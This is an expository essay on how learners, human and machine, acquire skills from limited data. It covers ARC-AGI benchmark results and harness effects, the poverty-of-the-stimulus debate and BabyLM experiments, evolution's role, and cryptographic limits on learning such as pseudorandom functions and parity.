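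A machine can solve the puzzles differently from the way people do. In the first ARC competition in 2020, the winning program scored 20% by trying enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Together, that year's entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly with variations on this brute-force search. The designers made ARC-AGI-2 partly to defeat this kind of search.

By late 2026, even ARC-AGI-2 was nearly solved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the benchmark's private puzzles, and that the winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. All the winning programs can run offline. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, close to Claude Opus 4.5's score a year earlier. A system can therefore get a good deal of the knowledge it needs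 without pretraining on the web.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and presses a key or selects a square. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". This removed much of what Dubey and colleagues had hidden behind plain blocks. The designers kept distinct objects, simple physics and the idea that some things act with a purpose.

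Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game was included only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. This proves the games are solvable, but the threshold is low. If each person had only a 20% chance of finishing a game, at least two out of ten would still finish it 62% of the time. Six or more people solved many of the games, according to the paper.

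The score measures how economically a model plays. If $a$ is the number of actions it takes to complete a level and $h$ is the number taken by a middling player among the people who completed it, the model's score for the level is roughly

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limit on the credit for beating people. A level it doesn't complete scores zero, and later levels count for more. A model that finished everything in twice as many actions as people would score 25%, and one that took five times as many would score 4%. The foundation stops a run at about that point. The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it must have failed nearly all of the levels that mattered.

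Prior knowledge also misled models, as it had misled the people who ran to the princess. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that one common cause of failure was mistaking a new game for one the models knew from training. Both models scored under 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

Scores then rose quickly. They also came to depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

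| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness in December, 81.2% according to Faisal. OpenAI measured the 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that score by the value of remembering what one has already done. Nobody retrained the model between the two scores in that row.

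The higher of Astra's two scores seems fairer for a comparison with people. A person playing the game remembers why they made the last move, so a model that loses its reasoning after each turn doesn't have the same input. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between the scores as a reason to distrust the higher one, but the memory features contain nothing about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and objects only to software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies.

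A perfect score with either harness would not mean that a model had done something no person could. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and planned its moves from these notes, which is roughly the ability the benchmark's designers wanted to measure.

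### Could practice explain the rise?

The people who solved these games had never seen them before. It is harder to tell whether the models had, because companies don't publish their training data.

There is good reason to suspect that models have practised heavily for the older puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that a company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The private puzzles would still be new to the model, but they would closely resemble ones it had seen. As evidence, the paper cites a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC's files use those numbers for the colours, but the testers hadn't mentioned the numbers or ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, though the passage doesn't show how much this affected its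 score.

The designers tried to prevent the same thing with ARC-AGI-3. They released only 25 of its 135 games, and made the other 110 harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. An experiment before the launch suggests that this works against narrow preparation. Researchers wrote harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With such a harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness supplied knowledge that the model lacked, but that knowledge was useful only in some games.

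Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public and hasn't explained the jump in its score. ARC Prize attributes the jump to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of this kind. Witness is one person's benchmark and can't show what Anthropic did, but this kind of evidence would separate practice from general ability, and there should be more of it for the later models.

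Practice can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol gained 30 points from better memory alone. Practice wouldn't make the results worthless either, because the human players had a lifetime of experience with objects, and most had presumably played other games. Training on a million invented puzzles is another way to supply the prior knowledge that the condition requires, and it worked well enough that people's success on ARC correctly predicted the machines' success. By Chollet's definition, however, a score is weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know how much experience went into it, and nobody outside the companies knows that for the leading models.

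If the models learned to work out unfamiliar rules in general, they should soon manage many other tasks that people pick up quickly. If they needed vast numbers of similar puzzles, their success should carry over mainly to tasks for which a company can generate problems and check the answers automatically, as it can in programming but not in managing a school. The clearest evidence of which happened comes from the first weeks after a benchmark's release, before developers have had time to train models for it. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1%, although the harness probably lowered them. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

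## How children learn language from so few words

A company can train a model on a million invented puzzles with checked answers, but children don't learn to talk that way. Linguists were arguing about how children learn language long before there were machines to compare them with. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky argued that children end up knowing more grammar than the speech around them determines, so they must be born with part of it. This poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, like the inference from human performance, starts from what people manage to learn, but it concludes that the available data are not enough to learn it from.

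### The rule for asking questions

Chomsky's standard example is the yes/no question. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?", and a child could explain this by the rule "move the first *is* to the front". But that rule turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which is ungrammatical. The right rule moves the *is* that belongs to the main clause, and to apply it the child must treat "the dog that is barking" as a unit.

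Both rules fit simple questions, so a child who learns from examples alone needs to hear complicated ones, which are rare. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an estimate that under 0.1% of the sentences people say to children would show which rule is right. Yet children consistently follow the right rule from about age four and a half. In the best-known experiment, from 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children ask a Jabba the Hutt doll such complicated questions.

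Yang and colleagues set the argument out in steps. A learner has to pick the correct rule $h_0$ from a set of candidates

$$H = \{h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_n\}.$$

Children hear too little language to rule out most of the alternatives to $h_0$, the hypothesis they settle on. They must therefore have biases, specific to language, that steer them towards it.

Learning language certainly requires some bias, as the falling squares in the ARC puzzle did. The disputed claims are that this bias is specific to language and that the helpful sentences are too rare. In 2002, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz focused on the second claim and searched written material for such sentences, as *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) recounts. Even if only 0.1% of sentences are helpful, 10 million words would contain about 1,400 of them, assuming an average of seven words per sentence.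 Whether that many scattered examples are enough depends on the learner.

### What Gold proved

People often support Chomsky's argument with a theorem from E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). To see how it works, suppose the only sentences are "very good", "very very good" and so on. In language $L_1$ speakers may use one "very", in $L_2$ up to two, in $L_3$ up to three, and in $L_\infty$ as many as they like. The learner hears correct sentences one at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right guess and never changes it.

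A cautious learner guesses the smallest language that fits what it has heard. If the limit is three "very"s in a row, it settles on $L_3$ once it has heard three. If there is no limit, it raises its guess forever. A bold learner guesses $L_\infty$ from the start, which is right if there is no limit, but if the limit is three, nothing it hears will correct the guess.

No compromise between them works either. If a learner succeeds on all the limited languages, a malicious teacher can make it fail on $L_\infty$. The teacher repeats "very good" until the learner guesses $L_1$, which it must eventually do, because that is all a speaker of $L_1$ would ever say. Then the teacher mixes in "very very good" until the learner guesses $L_2$, and so on. Over time the teacher utters every sentence of $L_\infty$, but the learner never stops changing its guess. Gold proved that the same thing happens with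 any class that includes every finite language and at least one infinite one, which is true of all the usual mathematical families of grammars.

The proof depends on several assumptions that don't fit children well. The learner hears only correct sentences and is never told that a sentence is wrong. It has to get the language exactly right whatever order the sentences come in, even an order chosen to mislead it. It also has to be able to learn every language in the class. If the class contained only $L_1$ to $L_5$, the cautious learner would always succeed.

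Dropping the malicious teacher helps too, because the absence of a sentence then becomes evidence. Suppose that in $L_\infty$ one phrase in ten has more than three "very"s. The chance of hearing 100 phrases without a single one is

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003,$$

so a learner who has heard none can be fairly sure that there is a limit. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner can identify a broad family of grammars from correct sentences alone if speakers use each sentence with a stable frequency.

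Children's success therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. They only have to learn human languages, from people who aren't trying to trick them, and they don't have to match a grammar exactly, since no two adults have exactly the same one. Gold himself suggested that the possible human languages might be a narrow class, or that children get corrections that nobody has noticed. The theorem shows that a learner needs some restriction or some help, but not that the restriction is inborn or specific to language.

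### Counting the words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech that isn't addressed to them. That makes 26 to 91 million words by age 13. Estimates for the first five years, when children learn most of their grammar, range from 6 to 60 million.

Companies seldom say how much text their leading models have read, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. At the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token, that is 27 trillion words. The ratio to a 13-year-old's total is then

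$$\frac{27 \times 10^{12}}{91 \times 10^{6}} \approx 300{,}000,$$

or about a million with the lower estimate for the child. Warstadt and colleagues put the gap at three or four orders of magnitude, but their example was Llama 2, a model from 2023 that had read 2 trillion tokens.

This ratio exaggerates how much text a model needs to learn grammar, because Qwen3's training data cover more than any 13-year-old knows, including 119 languages, computer code and a great deal of factual knowledge.

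The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects to measuring children's data in words. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly $10^{14}$ bytes in total. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, so by this measure children aren't short of data. But blind children learn to talk, as Yang and colleagues point out, so what children see can't be the main reason they need so few words to learn grammar.

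### Models with a child's share of words

The more direct approach is to give a model only as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM competition has done this every year since 2023. Researchers train a language model on at most 100 million words or at most 10 million. A child hears 10 million words in the first two to five years. In the first round, the organisers supplied the text. A little over half of it was speech, mainly film subtitles, and only 5% of the text came from recorded conversations with children. The rest was mostly books and encyclopaedia articles. Later rounds let teams choose their own text.

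The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys to the cupboard are here" and "The keys to the cupboard is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table combines figures from Warstadt and colleagues and from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), a review of the whole line of research by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon.

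| Who took the test | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, an older design | 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Llama 2, largest version | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| People, judged individually | – | about 90% |
| People, with their answers pooled | – | 96% |

GPT-BERT scores about 4 or 10 points below people, depending on the human baseline, just as the gap in reading X-rays depended on whether Ng used one doctor or a team as the baseline. Llama 2 was trained on about 15,000 times as many words as GPT-BERT and scored slightly lower, so a shortage of words can't fully explain GPT-BERT's gap with people.

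Llama 2 and GPT-2 learn by predicting each word from the words before it. GPT-BERT also learns by filling in gaps, using the words on both sides. This makes it less like a child, but models of this type do better on BLiMP.

The early winners were also trained on their text far more times than a child could hear it. The 2023 winner went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, or 45 billion words in total, and its 10 million words more than 2,000 times, or 20 billion. The organisers defended repetition on the grounds that people go back over memories, but in 2025 they limited it to about ten passes. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that under that limit no entry in the 100-million-word contest beat the organisers' own models, which used the 2024 winner's design. The organisers' best model averaged 63.0 over a range of language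 tests, and the best entry averaged 58.4. In the 10-million-word contest, the best entry narrowly beat the organisers' best model, by 58.3 to 57.3.

The 2026 round kept these limits, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) also announced a new contest in English, Dutch and Chinese in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in that contest was 80.75% by early May, while it was still running. In September, Bazin and colleagues still listed GPT-BERT's 81% and 86% as the highest scores, and found that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently matched people on any grammar test.

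Making the training more like a child's has helped surprisingly little. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu et al., 2024) reports that none of the 2024 entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' models. The only such entry in 2025 didn't either, though the format of the pictures the organisers supplied may have been part of the reason. Models that got feedback from a larger "teacher" model averaged at most 54.4, well below the best text-only models. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from speech addressed to children. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of such conversations scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on as many words of Wikipedia.

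### Constructions that examples supposedly can't teach

BLiMP tests a lot of grammar that nobody thinks is especially hard to learn from examples. Chomsky's argument concerns rare constructions, and models have done much worse on those.

Yedetore and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained two kinds of network on transcripts of conversations with children and tested them on yes/no questions. The networks failed to learn the rule based on the main clause. Another team found that networks trained on the same transcripts did hardly better than guessing on sentences such as "Which letters did she file without reading?", where "which letters" is the object of both "file" and "reading".

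Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald present evidence on the other side in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024). They removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a collection of 100 million words. A language model trained on the rest still scored such phrases higher than jumbled ones like "a five beautiful days". It had apparently learned the unusual pattern from related, more common phrases such as "a few days".

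Yang and colleagues did the same for four constructions that linguists have long used to support Chomsky's argument. From a collection that was three-quarters speech, they removed the sentences that directly show the right rule, then tested the models on pairs such as these:

- *Questions:* "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against a version that moves the wrong verb.
- *Islands*, parts of a sentence that a question word can't come from: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
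- *Reflexives:* "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "The boy said the girl likes himself".
- *Wanna:* "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The table shows the share of pairs each model got right. The transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has the same general design as GPT-2. The five-word model only counts how often short runs of words occur, so it can't represent the structure of a sentence.

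| Construction | Five-word model, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 58% | 68% | 72% | 95% |
| Questions | 61% | 56% | 54% | 79% |
| Reflexives | 45% | 53% | 65% | 78% |
| Wanna | 77% | 78% | 85% | 44% |

After 10 million words, the transformer beat chance on all four, which Yang and colleagues count as evidence against the view that learning them requires inborn grammar. The evidence is good for islands. For questions and *wanna*, a model that only counts neighbouring words did as well or better at that size, so the transformer needn't have learned anything about structure. On questions, Chomsky's own example, the transformer got slightly worse with five times as many words. With 100 million words and the helpful sentences left in, it scored 52%, no better than guessing.

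Removing the helpful sentences had no consistent effect on the scores, so whatever the models learned came mostly from indirect evidence. But the scores depended on the kind of text. GPT-2, which was trained on far more text than the others, did worse than chance on *wanna*, probably because people seldom write the word. GPT-5.4, a far larger and newer model, scored over 90% on every type of sentence. Large amounts of text therefore contain enough evidence to learn these rules, at least for a model of that kind.

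Yang and colleagues also tried to give a small transformer some of what a child might be born with. They trained it on nested brackets before it saw any English, made its attention follow the grammatical structure of each sentence, or limited its memory early in training to imitate a toddler's. These changes improved its grammar in general but didn't consistently help with the four constructions. The results suggest that "children are born with a preference for structure" is too vague to explain what children do, though another inborn bias might still work.

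### One child's view of the world

None of these models had to learn what a word refers to. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a neural network could learn this from 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy sometimes wore on his head between the ages of six months and just over two years. They paired some 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to give similar codes to a frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to mismatched frames and words.

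In the main test, the researchers gave the network a word such as "ball", and it had to choose the matching picture out of four. It was right 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When the researchers trained it with the utterances shuffled, so that words no longer matched what the boy was seeing, it scored about the same as guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 67% on the same test. On clean photographs of objects, which looked unlike anything in the boy's home, the child-trained network scored only about 35%, while CLIP was almost perfect.

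The recordings cover about 1% of the boy's waking hours, so the network learned from far less data than he did. But it learned only some common nouns, and the transcripts had already divided the speech into words, which babies have to do for themselves. Vong and colleagues show that a fairly general learner can connect words with things using part of one child's experience. They didn't test grammar, where the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is strongest.

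### What a model's success or failure would show

In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach because they learn grammar with none built in. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) replies that Chomsky's argument was always about the gap between what a child hears and what the child ends up knowing. A model trained on trillions of words doesn't have that gap. This is a good answer to claims about large commercial models, but it works less well against GPT-BERT, which learned a good deal of English grammar from 10 million words. Bazin and colleagues, who take no side in the linguists' dispute, conclude that the models have neither refuted Chomsky's argument nor proved it.

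If a future model matched five-year-olds on all the disputed constructions after a single reading of only what they hear, its success would show that the words are sufficient for a learner with that model's inductive bias. If nobody had built grammar into the model, this would also refute the claim that every learner needs inborn grammar. The model's success wouldn't show that children learn the same way, just as Gemini's score in Kalamang didn't show that it had studied the grammar book as Tanzer did. The model also wouldn't be a blank slate, since engineers have spent years keeping the designs that learn language well and dropping the rest.

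A model's failure shows much less, because the model may be at fault, as it was in the weakest results on retinal photographs. Children also have more than words to learn from, since they see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak.

It is hard to say how much these extras contribute. Blind children learn language without sight. The amount of speech that adults address to children varies by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups, according to Warstadt and colleagues. It is very small among the Tsimane of Bolivia, yet children learn to talk in all these groups. So neither sight nor a talkative parent is essential. But a child who lacks one may make up for it with the other, and nobody has given a model anything like a real conversation with a parent.

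Some of the best evidence that children contribute something of their own to language comes from deaf children in Nicaragua. When new schools for them opened there around 1980, the pupils had no shared sign language, and they began to create one. Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004), in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language*, compared pupils who had arrived at different times. To describe something rolling downhill, the earliest pupils often made a single gesture that showed the rolling and the descent together, as hearing Nicaraguans do. Later pupils, who had learned from the earlier ones, usually made one sign for "roll" and another for "down". They had made the language more systematic than the signing they had seen. This tendency may not be specific to language, since children might divide up any complicated signal this way.

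### Evolution as the missing source

If children are born with something that helps them learn language, it presumably comes from evolution. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behavior comes from genes and not from clever learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. An artificial network starts without any of this, so its training has to supply both what an animal inherits through evolution and what it learns in its lifetime.

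The genes can't contain a complete wiring plan of the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least a thousand connections each. Naming the neuron at the other end of a connection takes about 37 bits, because $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$. A full plan would therefore need

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits},$$

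about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador concludes that the genome contains compact rules for growing a brain. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful, because rules that have to be short also tend to be general.

The same arithmetic limits what evolution can have contributed to language learning. At roughly four bytes per token, Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens would fill about 140 terabytes, nearly 200,000 times the capacity of the genome, so children can't inherit a comparable store of text. They could inherit a short list of preferences about which rules to try first, like CompressARC's preference for short descriptions.

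Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, accepts only part of this. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said there was a strong case that evolution had given people a lot of help with vision, hearing and movement, which their ancestors had needed for millions of years. He cited LeCun's observation that teenagers learn to drive after about 10 hours of practice, and said this was possible because their vision was already so good. He recalled that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had seen little variety because he spent most of his time in his parents' house.

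But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution can't have prepared anyone specifically for skills that hardly existed until recently. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period". He first included language as an example, then said that mathematics and coding were stronger cases. Language is a weaker case because people have probably been talking for more than 100,000 years, which is long enough for some adaptation, though Chomsky's critics dispute whether it happened.

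The driving example is weaker than it sounds. Ten hours is optimistic, since Britain's driving agency says that learners there need about 45 hours of lessons on average, plus 22 of private practice. By age five, a child has also been awake for some 20,000 hours, about the length of all the video of people's hands that Zheng and colleagues used to train their robot, although the child's hours are less varied, as Sutskever says. Engineers also designed roads, signs and cars for human eyes and reactions.

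People also invented mathematical notation and programming languages, and they mostly kept the versions that others could learn. The abilities people use for these subjects may be much older than the subjects themselves. Babies can tell eight dots from sixteen, and geometry draws on a sense of space that animals need. Most pupils also need ten years or more of teaching to learn school mathematics. Patel pointed out that models are already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, so Sutskever's claim has to be about how fast people learn and how reliably they use what they know.

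Still, the objections don't refute Sutskever's argument. A student can learn a programming language from one textbook and a few hundred exercises, and an evolved sense of number explains very little of that. Much of the rest may come from the student's schooling and command of English, but nobody has measured how much. Dubey and colleagues couldn't separate knowledge from learning ability in their video game experiments either.

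Zador and Sutskever could both be right, since a better way of learning would also have come from evolution. They disagree about what people inherit. If people inherit mostly knowledge about faces, grammar and moving objects, developers have to supply a replacement for each subject, usually as data. If they inherit mostly a better learning procedure, one discovery could improve machines at everything, and large amounts of data would matter less. The answer also matters for forecasts that use a human lifetime as a yardstick, because they depend on how much of the learning evolution did before birth.

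Sutskever makes the inference from human performance in its broadest form. He told Patel that the fact that people learn so well is "a proof that it can be done". But he added that neurons might do more computing than people think, which could make the same feat much harder for a machine. Asked how a machine might learn like the teenage driver, he said that drivers have an internal sense of how well they are doing, and that he couldn't discuss his other ideas in public. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this isn't really an answer. That is correct, but he doesn't need to describe a method to claim that one exists.

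## Two formal limits: secret keys and other people's goals

A method can exist and still be almost impossible to find. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a small program he had written for a computer in Manchester. Given a sixteen-digit number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for an untried number.

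The replies from Turing's program probably contained enough information to work out the program, but doing so would have taken too much computing. Other people's goals present the opposite problem, because even unlimited computing can't determine what people want from their behaviour alone. Turing could still predict his program's replies, and people constantly work out what others want, because they have something that the examples don't give a learner.

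### A function with a 128-bit key

Turing didn't prove that his program was safe. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, quote his challenge and show how to build functions that meet it, given one widely accepted assumption. A function here is a rule that gives every question a fixed reply. If questions and replies are strings of 128 bits, choosing every reply by tossing coins would require a table with $2^{128}$ rows, which nobody could store. A pseudorandom function instead calculates each reply from the question and a secret key, which can also be 128 bits long. Anyone who has the key can calculate any reply quickly, but to everyone else the replies look like coin tosses.

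The construction, which Bogdanov and Rosen review in *Pseudorandom Functions*, starts with a generator, a program that stretches 128 random bits into 256 bits that look random. The generator stretches the key into a left half and a right half. If the first bit of the question is 0, the left half becomes the new key, and if it is 1, the right half does. This step repeats for each remaining bit, and after 128 rounds the current key is the reply. Changing one bit of the question changes which half becomes the new key in that round, so similar questions get replies with no visible similarity.

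Goldreich and colleagues define "looks random" by a kind of exam. The learner can first ask any questions it has time for and see the replies. It then chooses a new question and receives the true reply and a random string, in random order. No practical learner can pick the true reply noticeably more than half the time, even though it only has to recognise the reply rather than produce it.

The examples still determine the key. To see this, suppose the function gives only one bit, "yes" or "no". A wrong key gives the right answer to about half of all questions, so each example rules out about half of the wrong keys that remain. After $m$ examples, the expected number left is about

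$$2^{128} \times 2^{-m} = 2^{128-m}.$$

After 128 examples, about one wrong key remains. After 200, the chance that any wrong key remains is below one in $10^{21}$. A few hundred one-bit answers therefore determine the key and every future answer, so a learner with unlimited computing power would make no mistakes.

For a well-made function, the best known approach is essentially to try the keys one by one. There are $2^{128}$ keys, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A billion computers, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. More examples wouldn't help, because the first 200 already contain all the information about the key.

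So a task can be easy to do but practically impossible to learn, even when the input and the training data contain enough information.

All this assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be one, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The evidence that they exist is that experts have tried for decades to break functions like this one and failed.

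### Learning to decrypt

Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, showed that much simpler kinds of rules can be just as hard to learn. They started from public-key cryptography, in which a user, Alice, publishes instructions for encrypting messages to her but keeps the decryption method secret.

The RSA system works this way, as a toy version shows. Alice publishes the numbers 33 and 3. Bob wants to send her the number 2, so he raises it to the third power and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 8. Alice raises 8 to the power of her secret number, 7, which gives 2,097,152. She divides that by 33, and the remainder is 2, Bob's message. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret number, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are much harder to factor.

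An eavesdropper, Eve, can use Alice's published instructions to create as many examples as she likes, each pairing an encrypted message with the original. If a program could learn to decrypt from these examples, Eve could read Bob's messages. So if RSA is secure, no practical program can learn this task from them, although Alice does it easily.

Kearns and Valiant then looked for the simplest rules that could hide such a secret. They found three kinds that are complicated enough: Boolean formulas, which combine statements using "and", "or" and "not"; finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states; and a simplified kind of neural network with few layers. A program that could efficiently learn every rule of any one of these kinds, even slightly better than by guessing, could break RSA and solve two other problems that cryptographers believe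 are hard, no matter what form it stored its learning in. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, showed under similar assumptions that Boolean formulas and these simplified networks stay unlearnable even if the learner can choose its own questions.

Kearns and Valiant contrast this with a one-time pad, a long list of random bits that Alice and Bob share in advance and use only once. With the pad, Eve's examples contain no information about the next message. Kearns and Valiant call the public-key problem "fair" by comparison, because there is a short rule to find.

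These theorems show that no efficient program can learn *every* rule of a given kind, but they don't imply that any particular useful rule is hard to learn, and neural networks learn many useful rules easily. If someone learned an ordinary skill from experience, then at least one learning procedure, the brain's, can extract it from that experience. Alice, by contrast, made the key herself, so she never had to learn decryption from examples.

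A forecaster should therefore worry most about the parts of a skill that people are taught or inherit. Brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and some of what evolution produced may take a lot of computation to find again. But nobody has shown that any human ability contains something as hard to find as a secret key.

### Learning from the steps

A learner that can't learn a task from finished answers alone may learn it if it also sees how someone reached each answer. The standard example is parity. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. For example, if the string is 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 and the hidden positions are the first, fourth, sixth and seventh, the bits in those positions are 1, 1, 0 and 1. There are three ones, so the answer is "odd".

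Anyone who knows the positions can do this in seconds, but neural networks have great trouble learning it from answers alone. Suppose there are 16 hidden positions and the network has found 15 of them. It is right when the missing bit is 0 and wrong when it is 1, so it scores 50%. Because even a nearly correct rule scores no better than guessing, gradual training has almost no signal to guide it.

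In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) trained transformers on parity with half of the positions hidden. When given only the answers for 32-bit inputs, the transformer had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. They then added intermediate results to the training data, giving the parity of pairs of hidden bits, then of groups of four, and so on. In the eight-bit example, the first pair is even and the second is odd, so the total is odd. With these results, the same kind of network learned the 32-bit task easily.

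They also proved a much more general result for a simpler type of network. Any efficient calculation breaks down into small operations that each depend on only a few earlier results. A network can learn each operation from examples because a rule that depends on only a few bits is simple. When the network later runs on its own, a mistake in one step can spoil the rest, but the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.001% per step, the final answer is wrong at most 1% of the time. So a network trained on enough steps can efficiently learn anything a computer can efficiently calculate.

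This includes functions with secret keys, since the steps of the calculation would give the key away. Attackers use this weakness by measuring how long a chip takes to encrypt something, or how much power it draws. They can sometimes recover the key from these traces of the steps.

Solving parity is far easier than finding a key. With 16 hidden positions among 32 there are about 600 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer could check them all within minutes. Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out an even better method in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. Each example is an equation about which positions count, and the school method for solving simultaneous equations finds them almost at once, usually from about 40 examples. The difficulty comes from the standard way of training neural networks, and Wies and colleagues note that even networks can be trained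 successfully from specially designed starting points. A current language model that can write and run programs could presumably recognise the problem and solve the equations, but it still couldn't find a 128-bit key.

Kim and Suzuki proved that a small transformer can learn parity in a single parameter update if its training data include the correct intermediate results. Their proof covers the parity of bits at hidden positions. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for the parity of all the bits in a string, but the guarantee is much weaker without the intermediate results.

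*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) showed that the network may need the steps only during training. The researchers proved that a simplified transformer can first learn parity with every step written out and then, as they remove the steps one at a time, learn to give the answer directly. So a network that computes parity directly exists, but training on answers alone can't practically find it. Similarly, in the earlier experiments on touch, a robot's policy could do without touch after learning from a teacher that had it. In experiments with counting tasks, however, the transformers did worse on unfamiliar kinds of input as the researchers removed more steps.

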